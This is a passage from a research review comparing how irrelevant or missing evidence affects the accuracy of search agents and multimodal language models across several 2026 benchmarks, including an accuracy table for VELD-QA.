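Between the second row and the third, removing the distractors while keeping the gold sources raised accuracy by 2.1 points. Wang, Wan and colleagues take this as confirmation that distractors harm the agent. But 2.1 points is about three questions, and scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 2.0 to 3.8 points, so the gain could easily be chance. In the last row, the model had only the gold evidence and still got more than half of the questions wrong, mostly because it misread or misused that evidence. In one of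 the paper's examples, an agent finds the right lecture video but reports the third equation instead of the first.

People with an ordinary search engine answered 71.4 percent correctly on a sample of 50 questions. The agent answered 40.1 percent correctly, but apparently on all 162 questions, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. People made 2.9 searches per question and the agent made 9.1. Of the sources people used, 38.1 percent were on the gold list, against 1.8 percent for the agent. This comparison is unfair to the agent because its figure seems to count every link its searches returned, about 64 per question, although it opened only three or four pages.

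A more telling difference is that 87 percent of the evidence the agent consulted was text, compared with 53 percent for people. Less than a third of the gold sources were text, so much of the agent's trouble came from missing evidence. It read articles when the answer was in a picture or a video.

Given the full set of tools, GPT-5.4 mini scored 8.6 points higher on these questions with the most reasoning than with none. The questions need several steps, so the benefit of working through them may have outweighed any added distraction.

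### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the strong models of late 2026. People wrote 15,000 questions about charts, tables and mixed page layouts in real PDF documents and marked the pages that contain each answer (the gold pages). Nine models answered 1,452 of them from images of the gold pages, from the three pages a retriever ranked highest, or from the whole document. For long documents, the models read the pages in batches and then combined their notes. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the models.

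| Model | Gold pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |

The three strongest models did better with the whole document than with three retrieved pages, and they came within 2.3 to 4.8 points of their scores with gold pages. Five of the nine models did worse with the whole document, by up to 13.3 points. So the strongest models lost more accuracy from a search that might miss a page than from many surplus pages. On documents longer than 100 pages, their gain from using the whole document shrank to between 1.6 and 3.5 points.

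Sourati and colleagues also split the questions about tables and layouts into 886 for which the three retrieved pages included every gold page and 153 for which they did not. Compared with their scores on the gold pages alone, GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower on the first group and 35 to 39 points lower on the second. Weighted by the number of questions, extra pages lowered these models' overall scores by roughly 2 to 4 points and missing pages by 5 to 6. The loss from extra pages is small, but each input had at most two of them, and the test included no blank or random pages, so it can't separate the effect of the pages' content from the effect of a longer input.

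The Gemini 2.5 models, from 2025, behaved very differently. Even with every gold page present, Flash lost 25.9 points and Pro lost 19.9. In 87 percent of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and MUSE Glimmer were equally accurate with gold pages, yet Gemini lost twice as much with retrieval, so general strength does not explain the losses. The line that Zhou and colleagues fitted to small models would predict similar losses for the two.

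Even when given only the gold pages, the best model scored 81.7 percent, and tables were the hardest. Adding human transcriptions of the tables to those pages raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions by 13.2 points. On tables from financial reports, accuracy rose from 27.7 to 68.5 percent. The transcriptions are redundant because they repeat what is already on the page, yet they helped far more than removing the surplus pages did.

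*GraphNIAH* (2026), a text-only test, asked GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash questions about graphs buried in very long inputs and varied the type of surrounding material, such as essays, code or Wikipedia text. Luna scored between 41 and 50 percent whatever the type, and Gemini between 72 and 88 percent, with no significant difference between any two types. Gemini's score fell from 71 to 60 percent as the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, but even that drop was not significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

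*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions they had answered correctly from memory. The models were given true statements about the wrong time, place or entity, such as a state's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asked about 2015. These statements alone led them to the wrong answer in 29.3 percent of cases, but in only 0.9 percent when the statement with the correct answer was also included. Each input held one or two sentences, far less than a search returns. Still, the result suggests that such statements mislead most when the right evidence is absent, which is consistent with the results for the strongest models on VELD-QA.

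Larger models do not automatically resist irrelevant documents. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), irrelevant documents that lacked the answer lowered an 80-billion-parameter model's factual scores by 30 to 40 percent compared with no documents. Training on questions with irrelevant documents cut the drop to 10 percent. This method is similar to the noise-injected training that worked for much smaller reader models.

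None of these studies tests a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra on questions that require a table row, a passage and a picture together, first with only that evidence and then with similar items added. The tests that control for both length and similarity cover small open models or, in MUDDLE's case, inexpensive commercial ones.
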